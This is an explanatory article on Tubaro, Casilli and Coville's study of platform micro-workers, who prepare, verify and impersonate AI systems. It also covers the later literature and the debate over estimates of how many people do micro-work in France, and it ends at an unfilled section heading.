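# "The trainer, the verifier, the imitator": Tubaro, Casilli and Coville on the platform workers behind AI

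## The article's question and the work it describes

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* is a research article about people who are paid small sums to do the small online tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on. The sociologists Paola Tubaro, of the French research organisation CNRS, and Antonio Casilli, of the engineering school Télécom Paris, wrote it with the management scholar Marion Coville, of the University of Poitiers. It appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in April 2020 and is based on fieldwork by their Digital Platform Labour (DiPLab) project in France in 2017 and 2018. It mainly argues that platform workers train AI systems by producing and labelling data, verify the systems' outputs, and sometimes imitate the systems by doing the machine's job themselves, and that AI production will continue to need these workers.

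That is partly description and partly forecast. Fieldwork can show what people were doing in 2018, but it provides only weak evidence of what anyone will be doing ten years later.

### Micro-work and its platforms

The authors call this labour micro-work. It consists of short, low-paid data tasks that a platform hands out online to many interchangeable people. A worker might flag an offensive post, transcribe a short piece of speech or label an image.

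The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two Amazon employees, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, explained how it worked in the software magazine ACM Queue in 2006. One of their sample tasks was the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" Suppose a company wants that question answered for a thousand pictures. The company, called the "requester", writes the question, sets a price per answer of at least one cent, and decides how many people should answer. It can also require workers to pass a test first. It deposits the wages in advance, plus 10 percent for Amazon, and its software loads the thousand questions onto the site, where workers choose which ones to answer. If five workers are assigned to each picture, the requester can accept an answer as soon as three of them agree. Once the requester approves the work, Amazon pays the workers and the requester's software collects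 the answers.

A worker might contract with hundreds of employers in a year without ever seeing one, as Irani (2015) observed in *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers*. In the requester's program, the exchange looks like an ordinary request to a remote computer. Amazon intended this, and named the service Mechanical Turk after "The Turk", a wooden chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. The figure toured Europe and the United States, beating human opponents because a chess master was hiding inside. Amazon kept up the joke by describing its service as "artificial artificial intelligence".

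Amazon had built the system for its own use. Its catalogue was full of duplicate and conflicting product entries that automatic checks could not resolve, and its book-scanning software needed a person to identify whether Japanese text ran horizontally or vertically. Jeff Bezos then decided to sell the method to other businesses, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, and the public marketplace opened in 2005. It closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up. She joined in 2015, when an illness forced her to look for work she could do at home, and came to rely on the platform as a full-time job.

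Mechanical Turk was a marketplace platform that matched clients with individual workers for one-off tasks. Microworkers follows a similar model. Microsoft, by contrast, had its own platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), and the German firm Clickworker ran both a marketplace and a managed service for larger clients, including Microsoft's system.

Tubaro and colleagues complain that researchers often lump this work together with the rest of the platform economy. A freelancer who finds clients online does a whole project, such as designing a logo or writing a piece of software. The project is usually fairly long, and the client chose that particular person to do it. A micro-worker does a fragment of a project for a client who doesn't know who did it. The anthropologist Mary Gray, who studied such workers with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri for their book *Ghost Work*,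 asked the people hiring them what they knew about the workers. One replied, "Why would I want to know that!?" (Gray and Suri, 2019).

Ride-hailing and food delivery are also distinct from micro-work, because the driver or courier has to be physically there, even though an app coordinates the job. The categories overlap slightly. Some platforms pay people to photograph products in shops, which is micro-work in everything except location, and micro-work platforms occasionally offer a translation job that would suit a freelancer. Counting all platform workers together is useful for measuring how fast online labour is growing, but it is little help in studying AI, since designing a logo or delivering a pizza need not have any connection with the data behind automation.

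### Why machine learning needs labels

AI developers buy such clicks in bulk for supervised learning, which was the most widely used form of machine learning when the article came out. In supervised learning, a programmer supplies examples and an algorithm works out the rule from them. This helps with tasks such as recognising dogs, where a programmer would have little success writing down rules for what a dog looks like.

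Tubaro, Casilli and Coville use an example similar to Amazon's, telling dogs from other animals. The developer assembles a training set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a picture and *y* is a tag, either "dog" or "other". The algorithm adjusts a function *f*, which turns pictures into tags, so that *f*(*x*) agrees with *y* as well as possible across the training set. The developer then tests *f* on pictures that were not in the training set. If *f* has captured something general about dogs, and not just quirks of the examples, it will classify new pictures that nobody has tagged.

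Someone has to supply the *y*'s for this procedure by looking at each training picture and saying what is in it, and careless tags make the function less accurate. The cost can be roughly estimated from Mechanical Turk's 2006 terms. At one cent an answer, with five people tagging each picture and Amazon adding 10 percent, a thousand pictures cost $55 and a million cost $55,000. If we assume, just for scale, that each answer takes five seconds, the million pictures require nearly 7,000 hours of people's attention.

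Some objects are harder to label than dogs. Gray and Suri explain that a search engine needs at least a few hundred images already labelled "camelback couch" before it can recognise one, a sofa with a curved back. Justin, a stay-at-home father of two who labelled furniture, admitted that he had not known what a camelback couch was. He spent a great deal of time looking up such terms before he could answer, and because he was paid by the task, he earned nothing extra for that time.

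Developers need raw data as well as labels, so Tubaro and colleagues split the work in two. Data generation means producing the raw material, for example by taking a photograph or recording a voice. Data annotation means adding the information from which the algorithm learns, for example by tagging the photograph or marking what the speaker wants. The distinction seems more useful with a voice assistant than with photographs of dogs, which are plentiful on the web. The assistant's developer needs a huge number of recordings of different people saying things like "turn on the kitchen lights", and these may not exist until someone pays people to make them.

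The article also covers two types of methods that depend less on labels. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, for instance by sorting observations into clusters, so it still needs data but not annotation. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error, guided by positive and negative signals. The authors thought this was practical only in areas such as games, a judgement that is now out of date.

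### What earlier writers had found

Most writing on AI and work in the 2010s was about which jobs the technology would remove. Some economists forecast large losses. Others pointed out that machines had historically complemented human labour as well as replacing it, or expected employment to split between high-skilled and low-skilled jobs. In a typical report, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could automate at least 30 percent of activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Tubaro and colleagues note that these studies dealt almost exclusively with AI's effects on other industries. Few covered the people working to produce AI itself.

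Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and its social effects, coined the word "heteromation" for systems that look automatic but depend on marginal, poorly recognised human labour. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argued that older automation tried to keep people out of the process at nearly every point, whereas heteromated systems push critical tasks back onto people. Replying to the McKinsey report in *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) said that it had overlooked the many people who already work alongside machines for little or no money. They put the earnings of Mechanical Turk workers at about $2 an hour. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, have since applied the term to content moderators, data annotators and fact-checkers.

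*Ghost Work* approached the subject through the workers' lives. Over five years, Gray and Suri conducted more than 200 interviews and gathered tens of thousands of survey responses from the United States and India, across four platforms that included Mechanical Turk and UHRS. They use "ghost work" for human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that is hard to see, often because companies hide it. Joan, in Houston, labelled pictures that social media users had reported as offensive, and with years of practice made about $40 in a ten-hour day. That is only about $4 an hour, though it is twice Nardi and Ekbia's figure.

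Another of their cases shows how this work can be hidden inside an ordinary service. An Uber driver shaves off his beard, and Uber's software flags his account because the selfie he takes to prove his identity no longer matches the photograph on file. A worker who may be in Hyderabad has a limited time to compare the two pictures and clicks "okay". The driver then picks up his passenger, and neither of them knows that anyone intervened. According to Gray and Suri, something like this happened in about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States.

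They also offered an explanation of why such work keeps appearing, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". Engineers automate a task, and people do the parts the software can't. Their answers improve the software, and that job disappears. By then, engineers have moved on to a more ambitious task, where the software again falls short and creates new temporary work for people.

Tubaro and colleagues accept this picture and build on it, but they object that it is too general, because it establishes that people work behind AI but gives little detail about which tasks serve which stage of production. The objection is clearly right for heteromation. Nardi and Ekbia's examples include shoppers who scan their own groceries, volunteers in citizen science and people who write online reviews. In all of these examples, a company profits from labour it pays little or nothing for, but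 many of them have nothing to do with building AI.

It is less fair to *Ghost Work*. Gray and Suri do separate workers who step in when a system fails, as in the Uber case, from workers like Justin, whose labels train a system. But they don't develop this rough division by stage into a classification, and their book also covers work well outside AI, such as captioning videos and finding sales leads. The French team therefore had a gap to fill, though a somewhat narrower one than the article suggests.

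In the 2006 description of Mechanical Turk, an application sends a person a picture, the person says whether it contains a dog, and the application uses the answer. The person is doing a job that software cannot do. If the same answer is saved in a training set, it also helps to build software that can do that job. The task and the pay are the same either way, but the worker's prospects differ. A worker whose labels train a good dog classifier may be doing away with the need for more such labels, while a worker who is cheaper than a classifier has a job for as long as that stays true. Knowing that hidden labour exists is not enough to establish which of these situations is common.

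The article examines which stages of AI production need people, which tasks are stopgaps and which meet a lasting need, and where companies have reason to keep quiet about the human work. The answers matter for policy. If demand for micro-work is temporary, short-term measures will be enough for the people who do it, but if it lasts, governments will have to think much harder about working conditions.

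### Two expectations

The authors began their fieldwork with two expectations. They expected micro-work to supply the input stage of AI, in which workers generate and annotate the data a system learns from before it goes into use. This follows fairly directly from how supervised learning works. They also expected the need for human labour to be structural, by which they mean lasting rather than temporary. They based this second expectation on machine learning's growing demand for data and on Ekbia and Nardi's idea that some essential tasks will always go to people.

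They say explicitly that these expectations were not hypotheses to test in the strict sense. They treated them as hunches, which they stated at the outset, compared with what companies and workers told them, and revised where the evidence required it. This is normal in qualitative research and suits a topic about which so little was known. But an expectation that researchers can adjust as they go cannot be refuted in the way a hypothesis can, so the method is better at finding kinds of work that nobody had listed than at establishing how common they are or how long they will last.

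Tubaro, Casilli and Coville first expected to find micro-workers only at the beginning of the production chain, but their interviews soon led them to people working much further along it.

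## The three roles, and the documents and interviews behind them

To find out where along the chain people were working, Tubaro and colleagues gathered evidence from companies that make AI, platforms that supply them with labour, and the workers. People in AI companies understand the technology best, but they are often unwilling or unable to talk about the humans they use. Platforms know the market, but their need to attract clients and investors influences what they publish. Workers can describe a task in detail but often don't know what it is for. The researchers compared the three groups' accounts to fill gaps and check them against one another.

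Tubaro, Casilli and Coville relied mainly on documents for the business side. They compiled an inventory of platforms and data vendors from websites, press kits, industry reports and newspaper articles. It covers French platforms such as Foule Factory and IsAHit, international ones such as Appen, Clickworker and Lionbridge, and, for comparison, a few start-ups with little presence in France. They also interviewed three French clients and platform owners, partly to ask about things that companies don't publicise. Three is a small number for the group that understands the technology best, so much of the paper's information about companies comes from publicity.

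Tubaro, Casilli and Coville had far more contact with workers. They ran a questionnaire on Foule Factory, but here they use only one open question from it, which asked people to describe their last task on the platform. They invited 72 of the respondents to follow-up interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms and three African workers who served French clients through IsAHit, for one to two hours each. France was a useful place to study because it had several competing platforms, some of them purely national, while earlier research had concentrated on Mechanical Turk, which few people outside the United States use.

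### AI preparation

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville expected to find preparation work, and they found plenty of it. Most platforms offered to collect voice recordings for training voice-controlled devices. Appen advertised more than 180 languages and Lionbridge 300, while national platforms could supply French accents, the names of French cities and local acronyms. One company interviewed for the study made voice-assistant software and let customers order custom recordings from inside the product. It passed each order to a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Foule Factory and monitored the work.

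Many workers said they had recorded themselves reading a few short French sentences aloud, and some said they had to come up with five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather.

Annotation was also common. Almost a fifth of the questionnaire respondents had anonymised CVs. One understood this as removing details that could lead to discrimination. But the workers also had to tag where the name, birth date and address had been, which isn't necessary for hiding them. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville reasonably suspect that the client was teaching recruitment software how a CV is laid out, though nobody in the study confirmed it.

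In another task, workers marked the vegetables in pictures of salads. M., a 30-year-old teacher who did micro-work in her spare time, found this silly but adequately paid, and realised that it was for a nutrition app. D., who was 25 and unemployed, circled tomatoes without ever finding out why, and said, "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope". People who marked roads and tracks in photographs disagreed about whether they were helping with a video game or a census of racetracks.

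Tubaro, Casilli and Coville also count content moderation as preparation, because people have to label new kinds of material before software can learn to detect it. One interviewee, A., spent 30 hours a week for several weeks checking terrorist videos after the attacks of 2015–2016.

Software could already tell dogs from other animals fairly well, so clients were asking for more detailed image annotation, especially for self-driving cars and medical images. A worker might draw a bounding box (a rectangle around an object) or a polygon that follows the object's outline. The most demanding method was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object. Putting a picture into a simple category cost one or two cents, a bounding box less than ten cents, and segmentation a few dollars per image. At those prices, 100,000 pictures would cost $1,000–2,000 to categorize, under $10,000 to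 annotate with one box each, and $300,000 to segment, if "a few dollars" means three.

Platforms used machine learning to speed up annotation. One tool drew rough lines around the cars in a traffic scene, and the worker adjusted them. Figure Eight, a platform that Appen later bought, labeled items automatically when the model's confidence was high and sent the rest to people. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville conclude that automation had changed the annotators' job without removing it. This fits what the platforms were selling in 2019 and what they wanted clients to believe.

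### AI impersonation

The role of imitator came up when Tubaro, Casilli and Coville talked to people in the industry. K., who had founded a start-up in Paris, complained that his competitors claimed to use AI while giving all the work to people recruited through platforms overseas. "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence", he said. S., a student, had been an intern at a start-up that sold personalised luxury travel recommendations. The company said its system worked out customers' preferences from social media, but it did no machine learning and outsourced all its processes to people in Madagascar, so S. never learned the technical skills he had come for.

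Tubaro and colleagues use the term "AI impersonation" for people doing all or part of a job that an algorithm is supposed to do. They attribute it mostly to cost, since machine learning needs powerful hardware, expensive specialists and good data. Suppose a start-up wants software that recognises damage in photographs. It could buy 100,000 segmented images at $3 each, or it could pay someone ten cents to look at each picture that a customer sends. The segmented images alone would cost as much as having people look at three million pictures. At these illustrative prices, a company with few customers has little reason to build the software.

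Impersonation is not always fraud, however. Amazon never hid that people answered the requests sent to Mechanical Turk. Companies may also use people as a backup when the software gets stuck, or to learn how to write the software. In May 2019, humans still placed up to a quarter of the calls from Google Duplex, an assistant that phones restaurants to make reservations.

Julie Desk, a French company, sold an assistant that scheduled meetings by email. For the first eight months, its founders answered every request themselves and noted recurring patterns, which data scientists then turned into code. The company said in 2016 that the resulting software handled 80 percent of the work correctly and humans corrected the rest, but an operator still approved every reply before it went out.

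### AI verification

J. had worked for six months on the French version of a virtual assistant that a large technology company was already selling. She listened to recordings of real users, usually 3 to 15 seconds long, and compared them with the assistant's automatic transcripts. She corrected misunderstandings and spelling mistakes, and tagged background sounds that might explain why the assistant had understood one sentence and not another. Transcribers in other European countries were following the same guidelines in their own languages.

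J. heard the recording after the assistant had already responded, so she wasn't standing in for it, though her job looks a bit like impersonation because customers didn't know about her. Her corrections could help engineers stop the assistant from repeating a mistake, so she was also producing training data, but after the product's release. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville named this third role AI verification.

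Tubaro, Casilli and Coville found verification work elsewhere too. A., the moderator, also did relevance scoring, which means judging how well the results of a search engine or chatbot match what the user asked for. The three African workers filled gaps and fixed errors in documents such as invoices after software had converted the scanned images into text. Platforms advertised such services but didn't group them under one heading. The researchers attribute this partly to embarrassment, since customers may feel deceived if they learn that people are checking a supposedly automatic product, and partly to privacy. J. herself objected loudly to the personal information she overheard.

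### One voice assistant in all three roles

An invented example shows how the roles fit together. A company is building a French voice assistant that can turn on the kitchen lights. In the preparation stage, it pays several thousand people to record the request in their own words and others to tag each recording with the intended action ("turn on"), the object ("lights") and the room ("kitchen").

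The company then launches the assistant, and a customer asks for the lights in the *cuisine* while a noisy dishwasher is running. The software assigns a 55 percent probability to *cuisine* (kitchen) and 45 percent to *cousine* (cousin). The company has set it to send a clip to a worker when the higher probability is below 80 percent. The worker who receives this clip impersonates the assistant by picking "kitchen" within a few seconds. The lights come on, and the customer assumes that the software understood.

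Another customer makes the same request, and this time the software assigns *cousine* 90 percent confidence. It replies that it can't help. A week later, a worker in J.'s position does the verification, listening to the clip and correcting the transcript. The company then adds the corrected clip to its next training set.

All these workers listened to or spoke a few seconds of French. The last two did almost identical work, and their roles can be told apart only by whether a customer was waiting for the answer.

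### The evidence for each role

The roles do not have equally good support, as the table shows.

| Role | Platforms' publicity | People in AI companies | Workers | Press and company statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI preparation | The main service on offer | A maker of voice-assistant software | Recordings, CVs, salads, racetracks, violent videos | Figure Eight's founder on clients' demand for labelled data |
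| AI impersonation | Little, apart from Amazon's openness about Mechanical Turk | K. on his competitors; S. on his internship | Nobody who knew they were doing it | Google Duplex; Julie Desk |
| AI verification | Relevance scoring and transcript checks | No separate case | J., A. and the three IsAHit workers | Contractors who heard Siri recordings; Julie Desk |

Every kind of source gives evidence of preparation. The platforms had a commercial reason to talk up the human contribution, but the workers, who had no such reason, described the same tasks. The evidence for verification comes from fewer people, but they had done the work themselves, and J. knew what it was for.

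The evidence for impersonation is much weaker. K. was talking about his rivals, and S. saw what he described at only one company. The humans behind Julie Desk were its founders and its own operators, and "The trainer, the verifier, the imitator" acknowledges that qualified employees sometimes do this job. Google's callers don't seem to have been micro-workers either, since *Fabricar os dados* (Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) places them in call centres. So there is good evidence that people sometimes do the work of supposed AI, but not much that platform workers commonly do it.

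Tubaro and colleagues open their discussion of impersonation with a 2019 survey by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed over 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched their claims in about 60 percent. Newspapers reported that the other 40 percent, roughly 1,100 companies, didn't do AI. The survey doesn't establish that people were secretly doing the work at any of them. A company could have been using ordinary software with fixed rules, or it might not have built its product yet or might have published very little about its methods.

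The absence of worker testimony about impersonation is hard to interpret. Someone who labels a picture for two cents can't see whether the answer is going into a training set or straight to a customer, so interviews with workers would probably miss impersonation even if it were widespread. This is a good reason to ask companies, but a few cases don't establish a general pattern. An essay from the Social Science Research Council nevertheless cites the article for the claim that "AI first" companies "often" hire workers to impersonate AI systems, though the article doesn't show that this happens often.

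### Overlaps and a possible fourth role

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville describe the roles as three poles of a continuum, with many real cases somewhere in between. Impersonation and verification can both produce data that a company later uses for preparation, as the founders of Julie Desk did when they studied their own replies. Verification also overlaps with impersonation when people correct errors in real time. Julie Desk's operators approved each email before the client saw it, so they were both checking the machine's output and making sure that the machine appeared to work.

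This seems like an accurate description of the work, but it would make it hard to count how many people perform each role, because two researchers could classify the same operator differently without either making a mistake.

Some paid clicking may not fit anywhere on the continuum. In click farms, people are paid even less than for ordinary micro-work to like or share the pages of brands, celebrities or politicians, often through the same platforms that distribute data tasks. Search engines and rating systems treat likes as a sign of quality, so bought likes make their results less informative. People also help run many social media bots. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that all this could be called "AI disruption". They give it only a paragraph and leave it out of their diagram, which is sensible because these workers are spoiling the data of a system that somebody else runs. But click farming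 matters to the workers, who may find both kinds of job in the same place. Braz and colleagues describe click farms for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as part of the same market in Brazil as data annotation.

### How others have used and redrawn the roles

Braz and colleagues reproduce the three-role diagram in their study of Brazilian data workers and apply it to newer cases. They classify labelling noses, eyes and mouths for face recognition as preparation. As an example of impersonation, they add a French shop-surveillance system whose "AI" was partly people in Madagascar watching live video. Two of the three authors also wrote the original article, so the study extends their own scheme rather than testing it independently.

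Braz and colleagues discuss one hard-to-classify example under verification. OpenAI used the outsourcing firm Sama to have Kenyan workers, on less than $2 an hour, label descriptions of violence and abuse so that ChatGPT would be less "toxic". Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, put the same work under "AI preparation", a term they use much more broadly than Braz and colleagues do. Their "preparation" is one of four parts of the supply chain, alongside infrastructure, deployment and electronic waste, and it includes the engineers who design the model as well as the people who check its results.

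Uma Rani and Rishabh Kumar Dhir, of the International Labour Organization (ILO), write about similar work under the name "deceptive AI". In *AI-enabled business model and human-in-the-loop (deceptive AI)* (2024), they write that companies rely on people to train, develop, monitor and service AI. In a shorter piece, *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, they give the example of virtual assistants, for which workers transcribe audio, verify the assistant's interpretation, and schedule meetings when the software struggles. These tasks closely resemble preparation, verification and impersonation.

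*Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024) also adds to the limited evidence on impersonation. It reports that two scheduling services, X.ai and Clara, had workers pretend to be chatbots. Scheduling by email suits this arrangement because nobody expects an instant reply. But impersonation and deception are different. Amazon was open about Mechanical Turk, so its workers could replace an algorithm without deceiving the client, while J. was hidden from the assistant's users even though she replaced nothing.

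Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) published the most developed alternative, *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, in *Big Data & Society*, the same journal as the original. They think researchers have paid too little attention to who organises the work. They drew on a decade of research on platforms and outsourcing firms, and in spring 2023 they visited three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda to observe the work and interview staff and managers.

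Their classification has two parts. The first sorts organisations by whether the workers are scattered freelancers or on-site employees, whether the organisation specialises in AI data, and whether it is an outside supplier or part of the AI company. This gives six types, including generalist platforms such as Mechanical Turk, specialised outsourcing firms such as Sama, and internal platforms such as Microsoft's UHRS. The second part is a "pipeline" of stages: collecting data, curating it, annotating it, checking the annotations, training the model, and evaluating its results.

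Curation means choosing which data are worth annotating, such as the few useful moments in hours of driving footage. It isn't one of the three roles. Muldoon and colleagues say that platform workers don't usually do it, which would explain why a study of platform workers didn't find it. They also distinguish two kinds of checking. At Sama, quality analysts reviewed the annotators' work before the client trained a model on it, and the minimum accuracy was 95 percent, or 98 to 99 percent for some projects. Verification in J.'s sense comes later and checks the output of a trained model.

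The type of organisation makes a difference to the worker. Sama's annotators received training for particular tasks, many stayed for three to five years, and supervisors raised ambiguous cases with the client. D., who circled tomatoes on a platform, had nothing like that. Employees in one building can also go on strike together far more easily than strangers online can. Pay may differ too, though employees don't always earn more. Rani and Williams (2026), in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, report from ILO surveys in 2022–23 that Indian data workers earned $3.90 an hour on platforms but $2.20 in outsourcing firms, while Kenyans earned $1.10 in both. Tubaro and colleagues mention that some vendors hire employees for this work, but their three roles don't distinguish these employees from platform workers.

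The two schemes can be combined, since one classifies work by what it does for the system and the other by who organises it. J.'s job would be verification whether she did it through a platform, in an outsourcing centre or at the technology company's own offices.

The newer scheme does not fully account for impersonation. Muldoon and colleagues mention it when they summarise the earlier article, but they define AI data work as labour that supports machine learning by preparing and evaluating data and outputs, and their pipeline has no stage for people who do the machine's job. They could place Julie Desk's operators once there was software to check, but not its founders during the eight months when they answered the emails themselves. The travel start-up where S. was an intern is even harder to place, because it did no machine learning and so had no pipeline.

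## Surveys and later fieldwork: how many workers, and where each role is done

The DiPLab team had more evidence about the size of this workforce than they put in the article. In 2018 they posted a questionnaire on Foule Factory as a paid task and collected 908 valid responses. It took about 25 minutes and covered education, family, housework, income, other jobs, and how often people did micro-work and how much they earned from it. From it, Tubaro and colleagues used only the open question about each worker's last task in the article, and they covered the number of workers in a separate report.

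DiPLab's funders included the trade union Force Ouvrière, the research centre Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris-Saclay, and France Stratégie, a service of the French prime minister's office. The platform Foule Factory gave logistical and financial help with the survey, as Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) acknowledge in *How many people microwork in France?*. A high count would have suited both the union, which had reason to draw attention to a neglected workforce, and the platform, which had reason to look big. But the team published their method in enough detail for other researchers to check, and three of them soon did.

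### Three numbers for France

Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli estimated that France had 14,903 "very active" micro-workers, 52,337 "routine" ones who connected at least once a month, and 266,126 "casual" ones. *Le Monde* used the largest group for its headline in February 2019, reporting that France had more than 250,000 micro-workers.

That figure starts from the accounts that seven platforms advertised, about 11 million worldwide. Most platforms didn't say how many of these belonged to people in France, so Le Ludec and colleagues worked it out from web traffic. About 29 percent of visitors to the platform Ferpection came from France, for example, so they assumed that 29 percent of its 50,000 account holders lived there. This gave 319,096 French accounts in all. In the questionnaire, 16.6 percent of respondents used more than one platform, so the team cut the total by 16.6 percent to avoid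 counting people twice. (Respondents used 1.27 platforms each on average, so it would have been more accurate to divide by 1.27. That gives about 251,000, which hardly changes the picture.)

For the middle figure, they added up the monthly visitors from France to the platforms' worker pages, mostly using traffic estimates from SimilarWeb, and made the same cut.

The smallest figure comes from capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose 500 people answer a questionnaire on a platform. A few weeks later it goes up again and 400 people answer, of whom 100 had also answered the first time. So a quarter of the second group had taken part before. If the second group is a fair sample of the platform's workers, about a quarter of all the workers took part the first time. That quarter was 500 people, so there must be about 2,000 workers. In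 general, if *n*₁ people answer the first time, *n*₂ answer the second time and *m* answer both times, the estimated population is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The team posted the DiPLab questionnaire twice, 23 days apart, and received 505 and then 492 valid responses. Since 89 people answered both times, the team estimated the number of active workers as 505 × 492 / 89, or about 2,792. This was 5.6 percent of the 50,000 workers that Foule Factory advertised. The team then assumed that the same share of all 319,096 French accounts was active and removed 16.6 percent for double counting, which gave an estimate of 14,903 active workers.

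The formula works only if nobody joins or leaves between the two rounds and everyone is equally likely to answer. The second condition fails here because people who check the platform all day tend to answer in both rounds, which raises *m* and makes *N* too small. Le Ludec and colleagues tried two corrections. The first took its measure of how unevenly people work from a study of Mechanical Turk, and gave an estimate of 34,166 workers on Foule Factory. The second used their own respondents' reports of how many tasks they had done in the past month, and gave 6,531. Since the same answers can produce estimates from 2,800 to 34,000, the method is a shaky basis for a national total.

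The team had told workers to answer only once, which also caused an error in the opposite direction. In the invented example, suppose 50 of the 100 repeaters obey this instruction. The second round then has 350 respondents, 50 of them repeaters, and the formula gives 500 × 350 / 50 = 3,500, although the platform still has only 2,000 workers.

### The rival survey

Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2019) raised this problem in *Emportés par la foule* ("Carried away by the crowd"). Le Ludec and colleagues had mentioned the instruction as a reason to think their estimate was too low. The critics are right that it has the opposite effect, because excluding repeat respondents can only raise the estimate. Two rounds of answers are not enough to tell whether this error is larger or smaller than the one from unequal activity.

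They objected more strongly to the figure in the headline. Many people sign up, look around and never return, so counting accounts overstates the number of workers. Le Ludec and colleagues had warned that platforms inflate their numbers this way, but still described the account holders as "casual" micro-workers.

The middle figure has a similar weakness. Le Ludec and colleagues argued that the visitors must be workers because they stayed so long, nearly 27 minutes on average at Foule Factory. Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues replied that a few people who stay connected all day can raise the average. If nine people visit for two minutes each and one stays for four hours, the average is about 26 minutes, though the nine may have done no work.

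These critics, Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues, had run their own survey on Foule Factory. On 2 July 2018 they ordered 1,000 responses to a five-minute questionnaire that paid €1.50, one of the best rates on the platform. They got 305 responses in the first day and 559 in the first week, but needed about two months to reach 1,006. Theirs was often the only task available, so they doubted that many workers had seen it and passed it up. The platform's managers had told the DiPLab team that they could mobilise up to 3,000 people in two months. The critics therefore estimated that Foule Factory had between 1,000 and 3,000 active workers in total.

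Two thirds of their respondents earned less than €5 a month on the platform, and half had earned no more than €50 in total since they joined. Le Ludec and colleagues had compared micro-workers with France's 27,000 or so private-hire drivers and Deliveroo's 9,300 couriers. The groups might be similar in size, but these low earnings undermine the comparison because driving is usually a job.

Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues provisionally accepted about 15,000 as the number of people in France who used the platforms at all, not the number who were very active. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that accounts on other platforms are as likely to be active as those on Foule Factory, which had closed its registrations and removed inactive users. ClixSense, which accounted for about 40 percent of the estimated French accounts, let anyone sign up.

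### Why the two samples differ

In the DiPLab sample, 90 percent of respondents looked for tasks at least once a week. The critics published a fuller analysis of their own data in *De la foule à la première ligne* ("From the crowd to the front line") (Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos, 2023). In their sample, 14.3 percent of respondents connected several times a week and 22.9 percent almost every day, which adds up to 37 percent, although a footnote gives the total as about half. The two questionnaires offered different answer options, and someone who connected exactly once a week might have ticked "several times a month" in the critics' version. But including everyone who ticked that box raises the total only to 66 percent.

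They attribute the gap mainly to how long each questionnaire stayed online. For example, if 100 people log in to a platform every day and 900 log in once a month, a questionnaire posted for three days will reach all 100 daily users but only about 90 of the others. Daily users will make up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of the workforce. A questionnaire posted for a month can reach everybody.

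The critics saw this in their own data. Daily users made up more than half of the respondents on the first day, 30 percent after a month, and 23 percent by the end. The share earning more than €10 a month also fell, from almost a third of the first day's respondents to a sixth of those who had answered by the end of the first month.

This argument gives some support to the team the critics were challenging. In 2019 the critics saw no reason to think that capture-recapture had picked out very active workers, but if a short survey mostly catches frequent users, an estimate based on two short surveys will be skewed towards them too. That doesn't show that Foule Factory had 2,792 very active workers. Only about 370 of the critics' respondents connected several times a week or more. The DiPLab sample included about 820 people who connected weekly, so the critics must have missed some, perhaps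 because they ran their survey over the summer holidays. Together, the two surveys seem to fit a core of around a thousand frequent users better than one of nearly three thousand.

Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues grouped respondents by how intensively they worked. Women were 48 percent of the least active group and 72 percent of the most active. A quarter of the most active group was unemployed. The most active workers also got different tasks. Anonymising a CV paid four cents and took very little time, so workers competed for CVs, and those who were always connected usually got them. The DiPLab survey therefore probably overstates how many of the platform's users had anonymised CVs.

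### What became of the count

Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020) revised the team's account in a journal article, *Counting 'micro-workers'*. They kept the figure of 260,000 but described it as a count of registered users, and they called the figure of 15,000 very active workers speculation. They presented all the numbers as orders of magnitude. Because each came from a different method, they wrote, readers should neither add them together nor treat the smaller groups as parts of the larger ones.

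They also argued that idle accounts matter because platforms advertise them to attract clients and can email dormant users when a large order comes in. One man they interviewed had dropped out soon after registering and came back when the platform threatened to delete his account. This is a fair point about the platforms' bargaining power, but it doesn't make the idle account holders workers. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) dropped the distinction and wrote of the "participation of around 260,000 workers" in France.

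These figures are a poor guide to French micro-work today. Casilli and Tubaro (2024) surveyed 804 micro-workers in nine European countries for *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail*, and concluded that the work was less common in France than in southern Europe or Germany. Men made up 58 percent of this sample, whereas women made up 56 percent of the French sample in 2018. Part of the difference may come from comparing one country with nine, but Casilli and Tubaro also point to longer, more complex tasks that require a computer and are harder to fit around a job and children.

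The dispute over the number of micro-workers doesn't undermine the article's description of the three roles. J. corrected a voice assistant's transcripts whether France had 15,000 micro-workers or 260,000. The sample's many very active workers also helped in finding different kinds of task, because they had seen more of them. But a sample like this can't be used to estimate how common each role is. Even an exact count of micro-workers wouldn't be enough, because many tasks on Foule Factory were ordinary surveys with no obvious connection to AI, including one by Geneva researchers on French attitudes to refugees.

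### Where each role is done

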